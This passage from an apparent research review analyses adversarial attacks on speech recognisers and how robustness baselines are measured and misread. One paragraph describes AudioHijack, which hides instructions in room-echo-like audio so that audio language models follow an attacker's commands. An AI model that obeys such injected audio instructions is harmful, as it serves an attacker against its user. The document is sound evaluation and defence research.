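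As with Devil's Whisper, 100% means that at least one recording worked for each command. The researchers made ten recordings per command for Siri and Alexa, and an average of 6.6 worked. OpenAI's service ran Whisper large-v2, whose weights are public, so a real attacker could have computed gradients on that model directly.

These results differ from Abdullah and colleagues' zeros, perhaps because the attacks start from very different audio. The copies of DeepSpeech received ordinary speech with a perturbation that had to create a new sentence, whereas ZQ-Attack starts with a faint spoken version of the sentence already in the recording. Even with one surrogate, ZQ-Attack succeeded for 81% of commands on average, though with an SNR more than 5 dB lower than with four. This suggests that the starting audio accounts for much of the attack's success and that extra surrogates mainly help make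 the command quieter.

Listeners wearing headphones noticed speech in the background of 46% of the ZQ-Attack recordings and recognised 23% of the commands after a second hearing. More accurate recognisers also appeared easier to fool. ZQ-Attack may therefore have the same problem as ALIF, in that the audio actually contains the command.

### Changing features instead of samples

Two attacks from 2026 avoid this problem by making recognisers mistranscribe ordinary speech. Both rely on the idea that different recognisers have similar internal representations of speech, even when they respond differently to a given audio sample.

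Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, use a pretrained speech network, E, to convert a recording into a sequence of features. They alter the features and convert them back into sound with a vocoder, V, a network that generates speech:

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ), with the size of δ at most 10% of the size of E(x)

Whisper small is the only surrogate. The attack backpropagates its loss through the vocoder and adjusts δ for 50 steps, which takes about ten seconds per recording. Extra terms in the loss penalize jitter and high-frequency noise.

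The attack gave a WER of 75.4% on Whisper small itself. The transfer results were 53.0% on Whisper large, 42.1% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and 39.8% on one based on HuBERT, another network pretrained on speech without transcripts. On average, this beat the strongest existing method by 26.6 percentage points. WavLM, which extracts the features, is closely related to HuBERT, so shared pretraining may partly explain the HuBERT result. Liao and colleagues did not test any commercial services.

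Rebuilding speech with a vocoder could cause errors by itself, but the WER was only 6.6% when the researchers removed the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered audio with a WER of 5.5%, and they could not tell it from the original in 86% of pairs.

The attack also got past defences designed for added noise. Versions of Whisper small with adversarial training had a WER of less than 10% under PGD, but 67% to 71% under the feature attack. Their training taught them to tolerate small changes to the samples, but a vocoder can change many samples a great deal while the speech still sounds the same. As with GATAS, the results therefore cannot be compared directly with those of attacks that have a fixed noise limit.

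*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents T-SemAttack, which also adds noise to a recording but chooses the noise to make the recording's features as different as possible from those of the original. It does this for four surrogates at once: a speech tokenizer, HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and a traditional formula for summarising a sound's frequencies. Many new speech systems use a speech tokenizer, which converts sound into units for a language model to process. The attack needs no transcript, and it uses a model of human hearing to help place the noise where louder speech will mask it.

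The table gives the WER for seven recognisers that were not surrogates. The last three are commercial services. The English and Chinese tests each used 200 recordings from many speakers. The attack had an SNR of about 17.6 dB, so it was quieter than the random noise, which had an SNR of 15.2 dB.

| Recogniser | English, unaltered | English, random noise | English, attack | Chinese, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
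| Qwen3-ASR | 1.0% | 1.7% | 37.4% | 18.8% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 1.4% | 3.9% | 103.9% | 144.6% |
| FireRed-ASR | 5.9% | 11.0% | 65.4% | 19.3% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.0% | 2.1% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| iFlytek | 1.9% | 3.5% | 71.7% | 19.2% |
| Doubao | 3.0% | 2.7% | 29.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 1.9% | 9.8% | 49.5% | 60.1% |

This is strong evidence that untargeted attacks can transfer to current commercial recognisers without queries, but the effect varies greatly, and the attack barely affected Doubao in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues report an average WER of 81.9% for English, which overstates transfer because it includes HuBERT and Whisper, whose encoders the attack used as surrogates. The average for the seven recognisers in the table is about 60%.

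To find out why the attack transfers, Zhang and colleagues compared the surrogates' gradients and extracted the direction they most shared. In a test on 30 recordings, noise along this direction gave HuBERT a WER of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with that direction removed. This fits the idea that partly aligned gradients make transfer possible. But HuBERT was one of the surrogates, so the test does not show that Doubao or iFlytek is vulnerable in the same direction. In another test, shifting the noise in time cut HuBERT's WER from 193% to 14%, which shows that the perturbation has to line up with the speech it was made for.

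Cleaning the audio gave limited protection. On VibeVoice-ASR, two denoising programs left the WER at around 40%. The best defence, which adds noise and then removes it with a generative model, reduced it to 21.6%.

### Audio language models

Audio language models take speech and text together and can answer questions or carry out instructions as well as transcribe. Zhang and colleagues asked several of these models to transcribe the same recordings. The WER of Qwen2-Audio, an open model, rose from 3.0% to 97.3% on a set of English recordings. On the Chinese recordings, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose weights are secret, reached a WER of 81.3%.

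An attacker may be more interested in controlling what such a model does. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, which hides instructions in audio that the model processes for somebody else. The attacker can alter only the audio and does not know what the user will ask, so AudioHijack optimises the perturbation over many user requests. It also trains the perturbation to draw the model's attention towards the altered sound, and shapes it to resemble the natural echo of a room.

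Tokenisation, like neural codecs, interferes with ordinary backpropagation, so AudioHijack estimates the gradient by sampling, much as a closed-model attack does. But it also measures and steers the model's internal attention, which normally requires access to the weights of at least the model on which the attacker prepares the audio. Gradient estimation is therefore not a reliable sign of a closed-model attack.

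AudioHijack targeted audio language models, not plain speech recognisers, and aimed to change their behaviour. Its results cannot be read as word error rates, because a model might transcribe every word the user said and still follow the attacker's instruction.

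## The 2022 study that set a closed-model baseline

Yang and colleagues, from Amazon Alexa AI and Georgia Tech, presented their study at the ICASSP signal-processing conference in May 2022. They measured how well three recognisers withstood an attacker who had no access to their weights, and called the result a "closed-model adversarial robustness baseline". They used it to compare a new detector with four older defences. The recognisers are now dated and the study is mainly of historical interest, but it shows what such a baseline is for and how much detail it needs.

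### Recognisers, recordings and noise

The first of the three recognisers was an RNN transducer (RNN-T), which combines a network that processes the sound with one that keeps track of the text so far, and can transcribe speech as it arrives. The second was a Conformer, which combines a Transformer's attention with convolution. The third used wav2vec 2.0.

The test covered 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings. Yang and colleagues made the noise by evolutionary search and by zeroth-order optimisation, with at most 10,000 queries per recording and an SNR of 10 dB. If one attack on one recogniser used all 10,000 queries on every recording, it would take 20 million queries, or about 23 days of computing at a tenth of a second per query.

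For comparison, they added Gaussian noise, a random hiss, at the same SNR. It raised the WER by only about 0.4 percentage points, while untargeted adversarial noise raised it by 23.11 points on average. The damage therefore came mostly from the design of the noise, not its volume. Olivier and Raj found a similar contrast in Whisper later that year.

### Making the recognisers write "open the door"

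In the targeted test, the attacker tried to make each recogniser output "open the door". Yang and colleagues report the share of attempts that failed, so a higher figure means a more robust system. The table gives the average over the three recognisers.

| Defence | Evolutionary noise | Zeroth-order noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 7.31% | 24.63% |
| Local smoothing | 10.52% | 24.69% |
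| Downsampling | 9.84% | 24.60% |
| Temporal dependency | 86.52% | 90.77% |
| Speech enhancement | 81.25% | 91.36% |
| Bayesian detector | 91.94% | 94.13% |

About 93% of the evolutionary attempts and 75% of the zeroth-order ones succeeded against the undefended recognisers. These rates, in the first row, are the baseline for interpreting all the other rows. Local smoothing, in the second row, improved on the baseline by about three points against evolutionary noise and almost nothing against zeroth-order noise, even though a larger share of the zeroth-order attempts failed (24.69%, compared with 10.52% of the evolutionary ones).

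The Bayesian detector beat its closest rival by 5.42 points on evolutionary noise and 2.77 points on zeroth-order noise. The abstract calls these gains improvements in "detection rate", but they match the differences in the share of failed attacks. The lead looks larger when measured by the attacks that still succeeded. The detector missed 8.06% of the evolutionary attempts, about 40% fewer than temporal dependency did, and 5.87% of the zeroth-order ones, about a third fewer than speech enhancement. If each rate was computed from all 2,000 recordings, the sampling error is roughly half a point, so these leads are probably real under the conditions of the test.

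However, the measure counts an attack as a failure whether the recogniser outputs something other than what the attacker intended or the detector blocks the recording, so a detector that blocked every recording would score 100%. The figures for the two detectors in the table, temporal dependency and the Bayesian one, are therefore useful only alongside the share of normal speech each would block.

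### The detector and its rivals

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a range of probable values instead of a single fixed one. Passing the same recording through the network several times, with new weights drawn each time, gives a spread of internal values. Yang and colleagues' detector measures how far this spread differs from that of normal speech and rejects the recording if the difference is too large. An attacker may be able to imitate the typical internal values of normal speech without imitating their spread. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) had already used a network's uncertainty to detect adversarial speech.

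Three of the four rival defences come from *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018), whose first author is a different Yang. Local smoothing replaces each audio sample with the average or median of its neighbours. Downsampling reduces the recording from 16,000 samples a second to 8,000 and then converts it back to 16,000. Both are meant to blur the perturbation while leaving the speech intelligible.

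The 2018 study had already shown that neither downsampling nor median smoothing stops an attacker who knows about it. Against ordinary attacks on LibriSpeech recordings, downsampling cut the errors to about 40% of their previous level, but it nearly quadrupled the errors on normal speech. When Yang, Li and colleagues included the defence in a gradient attack, 92% of attacks got past downsampling and 98% got past median smoothing. The two methods' poor results in 2022 were therefore predictable, and beating them is only weak evidence that the Bayesian detector works well.

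Temporal dependency was a stronger competing method. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. In one example, the first half of a normal recording was transcribed as "then good bye said the raps", and the full transcript began "then good bye said the rats". An adversarial recording was transcribed in full as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half was transcribed as "he goes cancer". On LibriSpeech, the method had an area under the curve of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen adversarial recording would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one 93% of the time.

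Yang, Li and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks on this detector and concluded that it resisted them. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated it on every recording. They suspected a mistake in the earlier tests because those attacks had sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise, when they should always have succeeded. Their attack used gradients to lower two losses at once, one that pushed the whole recording towards the target sentence and another that pushed its first part towards the beginning of that sentence. They did this for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording to handle a detector that chose the cutting point at random.

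The detector barely increased the perturbation the attack needed, from a median peak of 41 units on the 16-bit scale without the defence to 46 with it. Yang and colleagues' cap of 0.01 corresponds to about 328 units, seven times as much. They cite Tramèr and colleagues' paper, yet their table shows temporal dependency stopping 87% to 91% of attacks. Both results can be correct, because Tramèr and colleagues' attacker had gradients, while Yang and colleagues' attacker had at most 10,000 queries.

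The fourth competing method, speech enhancement, uses a network to clean the audio before transcription. It comes from a 2020 paper with the same first author as the 2022 study.

There is no equivalent open-model test of the Bayesian detector, but results from image recognition give reason for caution. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues trained Bayesian image classifiers by four methods and attacked them with PGD. Detection failed even when the attack ignored the detector and aimed only to cause a wrong label. They also found that coding errors accounted for some of the robustness reported in earlier studies of Bayesian networks. They did not test the method Yang and colleagues built on, which adds random noise to the weights of an ordinary network, so the speech detector might do better.

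### How far to trust the numbers

The lack of an open-model comparison makes the table's defended scores much less certain than its undefended ones. The evolutionary attack already succeeded in 93% of attempts against the undefended recognisers, so an attacker with the weights could hardly do much worse damage, though they could probably succeed with far quieter noise. But if the Bayesian detector failed as temporal dependency did, its 91.94% would fall close to zero. That score therefore measures resistance only to two particular query attacks.

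Yang and colleagues describe their attacks as both "query-free" and query-based, but this matters less. They probably meant "gradient-free", since the 10,000-query limit only makes sense if the attacker queried the target. If the attacks had used no queries to the target, the 93% would be a transfer rate. That would be extraordinary, because phrases like this one never transferred even between Abdullah and colleagues' copies of the same recogniser.

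It is harder to tell whether each query returned only a transcript or scores as well. In their results table, Yang and colleagues attribute the evolutionary noise to Khare and colleagues, whose method needs only transcripts. But they also cite *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an evolutionary attack on image classifiers that needs a score for every label. The zeroth-order noise comes from *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), which also assumes that the attacker sees the scores. Yang and colleagues describe the targeted attack as minimising a prediction loss, which also suggests that the queries returned scores.

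If both attacks used scores, the baseline does not apply to the many commercial services that return only text. Khare and colleagues describe an attack that needs the network's output scores and loss function as "grey-box" at best. If the evolutionary attack used only transcripts, the two columns are for attackers with different access, and the one with less information did better. This could happen if the zeroth-order attack used its queries badly.

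The query limit may also have made the recognisers look more robust than they were. Some of the 24.63% of attempts that failed against undefended recognisers may have failed only because they ran out of queries. Tu and colleagues warn that inefficient attacks can give a false sense of robustness, and their changes cut the average number of queries by at least 93% compared with an earlier zeroth-order method. *GenAttack* had much higher limits, 100,000 queries for small images and a million for large ones. On large images, with about 268,000 values each, it always succeeded against an undefended classifier but took a median of 11,081 queries, so a limit of 10,000 would have stopped more than half of those attacks.

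This makes the 93% success rate look surprisingly high. Taori and colleagues' attack used about 30 times as many queries and produced its two-word phrases only 35% of the time, and Khare and colleagues' targeted search usually missed by a word or two. Yang and colleagues' attacks had to produce three words. Yang and colleagues may have had a better search method, or they may have counted transcripts that contained "open the door" among other words as successes. Their definition of the failure rate doesn't make clear whether extra words were allowed. If they were, requiring an exact match would make the undefended recognisers look more robust.

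They also state two limits on the noise: an SNR of 10 dB and a cap of 0.01 on the change to each sample. Noise that stays at the cap throughout has an SNR of 10 dB only when the speech has an average level of about 0.03. For louder speech, the cap is the stricter limit.

The Gaussian result suggests that the cap may have kept the noise quieter than the stated SNR of 10 dB allowed. A rise of 0.4 points is very small for random noise at 10 dB. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests of seven newer recognisers, quieter random noise at about 15 dB raised the WER by an average of 2.7 points. In tests by Prescott and colleagues, random noise raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 by 0.1 points with a cap of 0.005 and 1.3 points with a cap of 0.02, so a rise of 0.4 points would be unsurprising with a cap of 0.01. The recognisers and recordings differ between studies, and training on noisy speech could also explain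 the small rise. But if the cap did keep the noise quieter, the recognisers were easier to fool than the stated SNR implies.

The last problem concerns wav2vec 2.0, which is both part of the zeroth-order attack and one of the targets. *AutoZOOM* reduces the number of queries by searching over a short list of numbers, which a decoder expands into full-sized noise. The decoder usually comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and restore it. Yang and colleagues name wav2vec 2.0 as the encoder, but the attack needs the decoder, and wav2vec 2.0 has no part that turns its features back into sound. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess how they produced the noise.

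If the copy used in the attack had the same pretrained weights as the target, the attacker had part of the target model, and the wav2vec 2.0 result is not purely closed-model. The effect on the score seems small. Without a defence, wav2vec 2.0 resisted 23.39% of the zeroth-order attempts, compared with 24.76% for the RNN-T and 25.76% for the Conformer. It was also slightly weaker than the others against evolutionary noise, an attack that did not need an encoder, resisting 6.39% of attempts compared with 6.76% for the RNN-T and 8.79% for the Conformer. Leaving out wav2vec 2.0 would raise the zeroth-order baseline by about 0.6 points.

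### Later use

Later researchers do not appear to have reused the baseline. Prescott and colleagues cite the 2020 speech enhancement paper, but they measured the robustness of their own undefended models with gradient attacks. Shah and colleagues built their benchmark around open-model attacks, and the recent transfer studies each used their own recordings and noise limits.

A percentage measured on one set of recognisers cannot serve as the baseline for another. Researchers with a new recogniser would have to run the attacks again, and they would first need to know what the queries returned, which noise limit applied and what counted as success. Attack code is easier to reuse, and Olivier and Raj released a package of it in March 2022 with their study of several architectures. They also found that the relative strength of different attacks varied considerably between architectures, so even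 an exact repeat of Yang and colleagues' two attacks might understate the weakness of a newer recogniser.

The robustness ranking of the recognisers has not held up well either. Yang and colleagues found wav2vec 2.0 slightly easier to fool than the other two, whereas Shah and colleagues found wav2vec models the most robust to attacks on individual recordings, in both Spanish and English. The studies differ in the attacker's access, but also in the models, the noise limits and whether the attacker wanted the recogniser to output a particular sentence, so the reversal cannot be attributed to access alone.

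## How the setting changes the reported number

Take one recogniser, one recording and one limit on the noise. Of all the perturbations within the limit, one does the most damage. That worst case does not depend on who is attacking, because the recogniser transcribes a file in the same way whoever made it. Access only affects how close an attacker can get. An attacker with the weights can run any closed-model attack on a private copy and can also use gradients, so if both attackers have the same goal,

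WER(tested) ≤ WER(closed) ≤ WER(open) ≤ WER(max)

WER(tested) is the error rate that one closed-model attack caused. WER(closed) and WER(open) are the rates that the best possible attack in each setting could cause with a given amount of computing, and WER(max) is the highest rate that any allowed perturbations could cause. With unlimited queries, even an attacker who saw only transcripts could try every allowed perturbation and reach WER(max). There are far too many perturbations for that, so in practice the two settings differ in how quickly the attacker can raise the error rate.

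A WER measured on a random sample of ordinary speech may be too high or too low, but a WER measured under attack is lower than the worst case unless the attack was perfect. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Nobody can compute it exactly, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. If one attack causes a WER of 30% and another causes 80%, the model's obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 50 percentage points.

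A failure against a closed-model attack also counts as a failure in the open-model setting, since an attacker with the weights could have made the same file. Withstanding a closed-model attack is much weaker evidence. For example, Yang and colleagues' detector resisted 91.94% of one attack's attempts, but that result doesn't show how it would have done against a gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) tests its defence against open-model attackers who know about the defence, on the grounds that the results should carry over to more practical attacks. That reasoning holds only if the open-model attack is a strong one.

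Each attack shows only the minimum damage an attacker could do, so Carlini and colleagues recommend keeping the worst result for each recording instead of comparing the attacks' averages. Suppose a gradient attack ruins 60 of 100 transcripts and a query attack ruins 40, including 15 that the gradient attack missed. An attacker with the model's weights could run both and ruin 75. Those 15 misses may also mean that the gradient attack isn't working properly, since a query attack should rarely find errors that a gradient attack misses.

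### Seven recognisers under two attacks

Olivier and Raj ran a closed-model and an open-model attack on the same seven recognisers, using 100 LibriSpeech recordings. The closed-model attack was Alzantot and colleagues' evolutionary search, run for 2,000 iterations. Olivier and Raj made the search untargeted because a full sentence is a much harder target than a command word. They scored each altered copy by the loss on the correct transcript, which requires score access. The open-model attack was Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, run for 5,000 iterations.

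| Recogniser | Normal WER | WER, evolutionary search at 20 dB | Rise in points | Targeted gradient attack: successes | Targeted gradient attack: SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 25.5% | 20.5 | 66% | 14 dB |
| Recurrent CTC | 6.2% | 24.3% | 18.1 | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 21.6% | 17.5 | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer CTC | 5.9% | 20.6% | 14.8 | 100% | 40 dB |
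| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 13.2% | 6.9 | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 16.6% | 13.1 | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9% | 11.1% | 8.2 | 100% | 32 dB |

On the five Transformer and wav2vec 2.0 models, the gradient attack produced the chosen sentence every time at 32 to 40 dB. Evolutionary search raised the WER by only 7 to 18 points, even with 16 to 100 times as much noise energy.

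Although the attacks have different goals, a transcript that matches an unrelated target sentence gets nearly every word of the original wrong, so each targeted success is also an untargeted success with a WER of around 100%. For these five models at 20 dB, evolutionary search therefore produced a WER roughly 80 to 90 points below the worst case.

Some of that shortfall probably came from the search method, which was not designed for long transcripts, rather than from the lack of access to the weights. On DeepSpeech, a better method raised the success rate of targeted score-based attacks from 35% to 98% with the same access to the model.

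The ranking of the models is even harder to attribute to access. Of the seven models, the recurrent encoder-decoder looks the weakest under untargeted evolutionary search and the strongest under the targeted Carlini and Wagner attack, which failed on a third of its recordings and needed much louder noise for the rest. This reversal seems to have more to do with the attacker's goal, or with some other feature of the Carlini and Wagner attack, than with access to the weights. Olivier and Raj also ran untargeted PGD, which uses the weights to compute gradients, as the Carlini and Wagner attack does. The recurrent models were still easier to attack with it than the Transformers, as they were with evolutionary search, which doesn't use gradients.

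A recogniser can make errors easily under attack and still be hard to force into producing a chosen transcript. In a recurrent network, which processes the audio step by step, an early mistake may spread to later words. That would help an attacker who wants any errors and hinder one who needs every word to match the target. This is only a guess, and Olivier and Raj found the inconsistency hard to explain. The robustness of the wav2vec 2.0 models also depends on the attack. They did best under evolutionary search, and Shah and colleagues found them the most robust to untargeted PGD, but the targeted attack always succeeded on them.

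### Fixing the goal and the noise

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues gave all their attacks the same goal of changing Whisper tiny's transcripts of 100 sentences in any way. Ten listeners rated the sound quality of ten recordings from each attack on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Uses the weights | Success rate | Sound quality | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 100% | 3.73 | 200 |
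| SMACK | No | 100% | 1.31 | 300 |
| Evolutionary search on the waveform | No | 99% | 1.24 | 7,039 |
| GATAS | No | 98% | 4.81 | 5,067 |

Access to the model's weights makes no difference judging by success rate alone, but the attacks differ in sound quality and the number of queries they use. The two query attacks with ratings of about 1.3 practically destroyed the audio, while PGD's recordings still sounded fairly good. GATAS sounded better still because it generates new speech, but it used about 17 times as many queries as SMACK. When nearly every attack succeeds, any advantage from having the weights shows up as better sound or fewer queries. To see that advantage in the WER, a tester has to hold the noise level constant.

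Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* does this for DeepSpeech 2, a later version of DeepSpeech. Armory is an open-source toolkit for testing defences against adversarial examples. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues introduced its closed-model attack, Kenansville, in *Hear “No Evil”, See “Kenansville”*. They suspected that recognisers depend on parts of the speech signal that people barely notice.

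1. The attacker splits the recording into its component frequencies.
2. The attacker deletes the weakest components.
3. The attacker turns the remaining components back into sound.

In the original version, the attacker can use up to 15 queries to find how few components they need to delete to change the transcript. Armory instead sets the amount of deletion by SNR, which requires no queries. At 20 dB, the deleted components hold 1% of the recording's energy.

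Abdullah and colleagues report success rates of at least 85% on five recognisers with audio that people could still understand. However, most of these tests used single words, and they measured distortion by mean squared error, so the rates can't be compared with a WER at a fixed SNR. Armory's figures can be compared with one another. Each WER in this table measures the output against the correct transcript. The normal WER was 10%, or 11% in the tests for the last column.

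| SNR | Kenansville | PGD, untargeted | PGD, random target sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 27% | 46% | 103% |
| 30 dB | 11% | 46% | 102% |
| 40 dB | 10% | 33% | 88% |

At 30 dB, a tester who ran only Kenansville would have found a rise of one point and might have called the recogniser robust. Untargeted PGD added 36 points with the same recogniser, goal and SNR. This comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of access than Olivier and Raj's table does, although Armory used 100 recordings for PGD and 1,000 for Kenansville. But Kenansville gets no feedback from the recogniser, so the gap shows how much gradients add compared with no feedback. An attack with thousands of queries would presumably do better than Kenansville.

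The last column shows how much the attack's objective matters even with the same access. When Armory aimed PGD at a random sentence of similar length, the WER at 40 dB was 88%, compared with 33% for untargeted PGD. This 55-point difference is more than twice the 23-point difference between untargeted PGD and Kenansville. Both PGD columns count errors against the correct transcript, so the targeted version was the stronger attack, and 33% was a poor estimate of the worst case.

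There was already a sign of this in the untargeted column, where the WER is 46% at both 20 and 30 dB, although the attacker has ten times as much noise energy at 20 dB. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that a larger noise limit always makes the attack more successful, because if it doesn't, the attack is probably flawed. In Armory's tests with multi-channel audio, the same kind of attack gave WERs of 96%, 59% and 38%, which is closer to the expected pattern.

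The CTC loss may explain why untargeted PGD did so badly. If an attack lowers the probability of one required letter to 10⁻²⁰, the loss rises by about 46 even if the rest of the transcript stays intact. Untargeted PGD can therefore raise the loss a lot while causing few errors. A targeted attack must replace the whole sentence to lower its own loss. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both kinds of attack because making the right answer less likely and making a wrong one more likely are different optimisation problems.

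The "Adversarial WER" column in Armory's full table also includes two scores of 11% with nearly opposite meanings. One is for Kenansville at 30 dB, and it means the attack did almost no damage. The other is for a targeted attack designed to be inaudible. That score apparently measures how far the transcript is from the attacker's sentence, because it falls from 63% to 11% as the number of iterations rises from 100 to 400. For that attack, 11% is close to complete success.

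An attack can also seriously change a sentence's meaning while keeping the WER against the correct transcript low. In a later test, Armory chose targets that contradicted the original by changing a few key words. Turning "he is a good person" into "he is a bad person", for instance, gives a WER of only 20%. Armory therefore counted how often the output contradicted the original sentence, which was 5% of the time without an attack, 53% at 40 dB and 95% at 30 dB.

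### When gradients mislead

Sometimes a closed-model attack does more damage than an open-model one. The chain of inequalities still holds, because it compares the best attacks in each setting, and here the open-model attack was weak, often because of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe several ways a defence can make gradients useless. The defence may include an operation without a usable derivative, or add randomness so that each gradient belongs to a slightly different model. It may also process the input through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

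Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds every audio sample to the nearest 0.01 before the recogniser receives it. A tiny change to a sample almost never changes the rounded value, so backpropagation returns a gradient of zero for every sample. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the WER under attack stays near its normal level. The zeroth-order attack described earlier would still work, because an attacker with score access can change the samples by 0.01 and measure the change in loss without needing a derivative.

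Uesato and colleagues used this method to test defences for image classifiers. PixelDefend, which tries to clean an image before classification, had an accuracy of 75% under the attacks in its original evaluation. Their query-style attack reduced it to less than 10%. Another defence, a denoiser, also had an accuracy of 75% when it was originally tested on adversarial images prepared on the undefended model. That fell to 0% when Uesato and colleagues attacked it properly. In both cases, the original attacks had failed to find adversarial images that existed.

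Open-model attackers can usually overcome masked gradients by using better gradient estimates. Seven of nine defences presented at a 2018 machine learning conference as robust to white-box attacks relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They used approximate gradients, as Prescott and colleagues later did against neural codecs, and for randomised defences they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

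Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) provide a likely case of masking in audio in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*. They used PGD to attack four open-source networks that remove background noise from speech, and hid the perturbation beneath louder parts of the recording. Because these networks output sound instead of text, the researchers measured the damage with STOI, an automatic score of how intelligible speech is.

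| Denoiser | Change in STOI under attack |
|---|---|
| MP-SENet | −1.25 |
| Demucs | −1.08 |
| FRCRN | −0.99 |
| Full-SubNet+ | −0.49 |

Full-SubNet+ looks about twice as robust as the others, which Schwarzer and colleagues attribute to exploding gradients. During the attack, the gradient's norm often reached 10³⁰ or more, and limiting its size did not fix the numerical problems. Values that large can arise when a network multiplies many factors together, just as doubling a number 100 times makes it about 10³⁰ times larger. A slope that steep describes the loss only over a tiny distance, so the gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of any step large enough to be useful.

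Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that Full-SubNet+ might be more vulnerable to black-box attacks, but they did not run a query attack. They tried perturbations made for the other three denoisers, which had almost no effect. This doesn't settle the question, because those perturbations also failed on every other denoiser they were not made for. A query attack would be a fairer test. A denoiser returns the whole cleaned recording, so an attacker who has the original speech can calculate STOI exactly after each query. Until someone tries this, the −0.49 should count only as a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do to Full-SubNet+.

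Masking may also affect the speech recognisers in Olivier and Raj's study. Encoder-decoders did better than CTC models under PGD, and Olivier and Raj suspected that the encoder-decoders' extra depth was interfering with the gradients. The results of evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, fit this explanation. The search raised the WER of the encoder-decoders by two or three points more than that of the matching CTC models, but with 100 recordings, such a small difference could be chance.

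Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking besides a query attack that beats a gradient attack. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, random noise may find errors that PGD misses, or an attack with no noise limit may still fail. *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) reports similar checks on a speaker recognition system. PGD did more damage than a one-step attack, accuracy fell towards zero as the noise limit grew, and attacks prepared on other models did less damage than open-model attacks. These results suggest that masking does not explain the system's robustness, but the last is weak evidence because attacks prepared on other models can fail for unrelated reasons. The paper's checks did not include a query attack.

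Query attacks can also miss vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues note that randomised models are the most common kind to defeat them. If a defence adds fresh noise to every query, two nearly identical recordings can return different losses by chance, and the attacker cannot tell which change helped. An attacker with the weights can average over the randomness more efficiently. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022), gradient attacks that averaged in this way defeated random defences, but the defences still resisted query attacks. A closed-model test would have greatly overstated their robustness.

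### Comparing 27% with 25.5%

Two of the scores above come from untargeted closed-model attacks at 20 dB on recurrent networks without a defence. Kenansville gave DeepSpeech 2 a WER of 27%, and evolutionary search gave Olivier and Raj's recurrent encoder-decoder a WER of 25.5%. These scores would show that the two recognisers are about equally robust only if the conditions in the table matched.

| Condition | DeepSpeech 2, 27% | Recurrent encoder-decoder, 25.5% |
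|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any error | Any error |
| SNR | 20 dB | 20 dB on average |
| Query budget | None | 2,000 iterations, each with many queries |
| Output access | None | Loss on the correct transcript |
| Data | 1,000 recordings, normal WER 10% | 100 recordings, normal WER 5.0% |
| Adaptation to a defence | No defence | No defence |

The data alone are enough to reverse the order. DeepSpeech 2 made twice as many errors before the attack, so its WER rose by 17 points, compared with 20.5 for the encoder-decoder. The SNRs also differ slightly, because Olivier and Raj capped the change to each sample at the same level for every recording, which put quiet recordings below 20 dB and loud ones above it.

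Queries and output access make a much bigger difference. Kenansville made no queries to DeepSpeech 2, while evolutionary search received the encoder-decoder's loss after every query. If each of its 2,000 iterations tested 50 copies, it used 100,000 queries per recording. The 27% is therefore what DeepSpeech 2 loses to an attack that uses no information about it, while the 25.5% is what the encoder-decoder loses after prolonged querying. DeepSpeech 2 might do far worse under evolutionary search. Even with the same number of queries, a tester would need to know whether each attack had stopped improving. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the result changes.

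Olivier and Raj also ran Kenansville on their own models and found little effect at SNRs above 20 dB. Armory found the same for DeepSpeech 2 at 30 and 40 dB. The recognisers therefore look similar on the one attack that both used, but mainly because the attack is too weak at those levels to show a difference.

The last condition matters when the system has a defence. The 2022 speaker recognition study tested one that compresses audio in the AAC format at a constant bit rate. Under FAKEBOB, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, the undefended system identified 19.8% of recordings correctly. Compression raised this to 76.4%, but the attack recordings had been made using the undefended system. When the attack's queries also passed through the compression, accuracy fell to 23.1%, only 3.3 percentage points above the undefended system. Ordinary PGD cut the defended system's accuracy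 to 2.8% without adapting to the compression.

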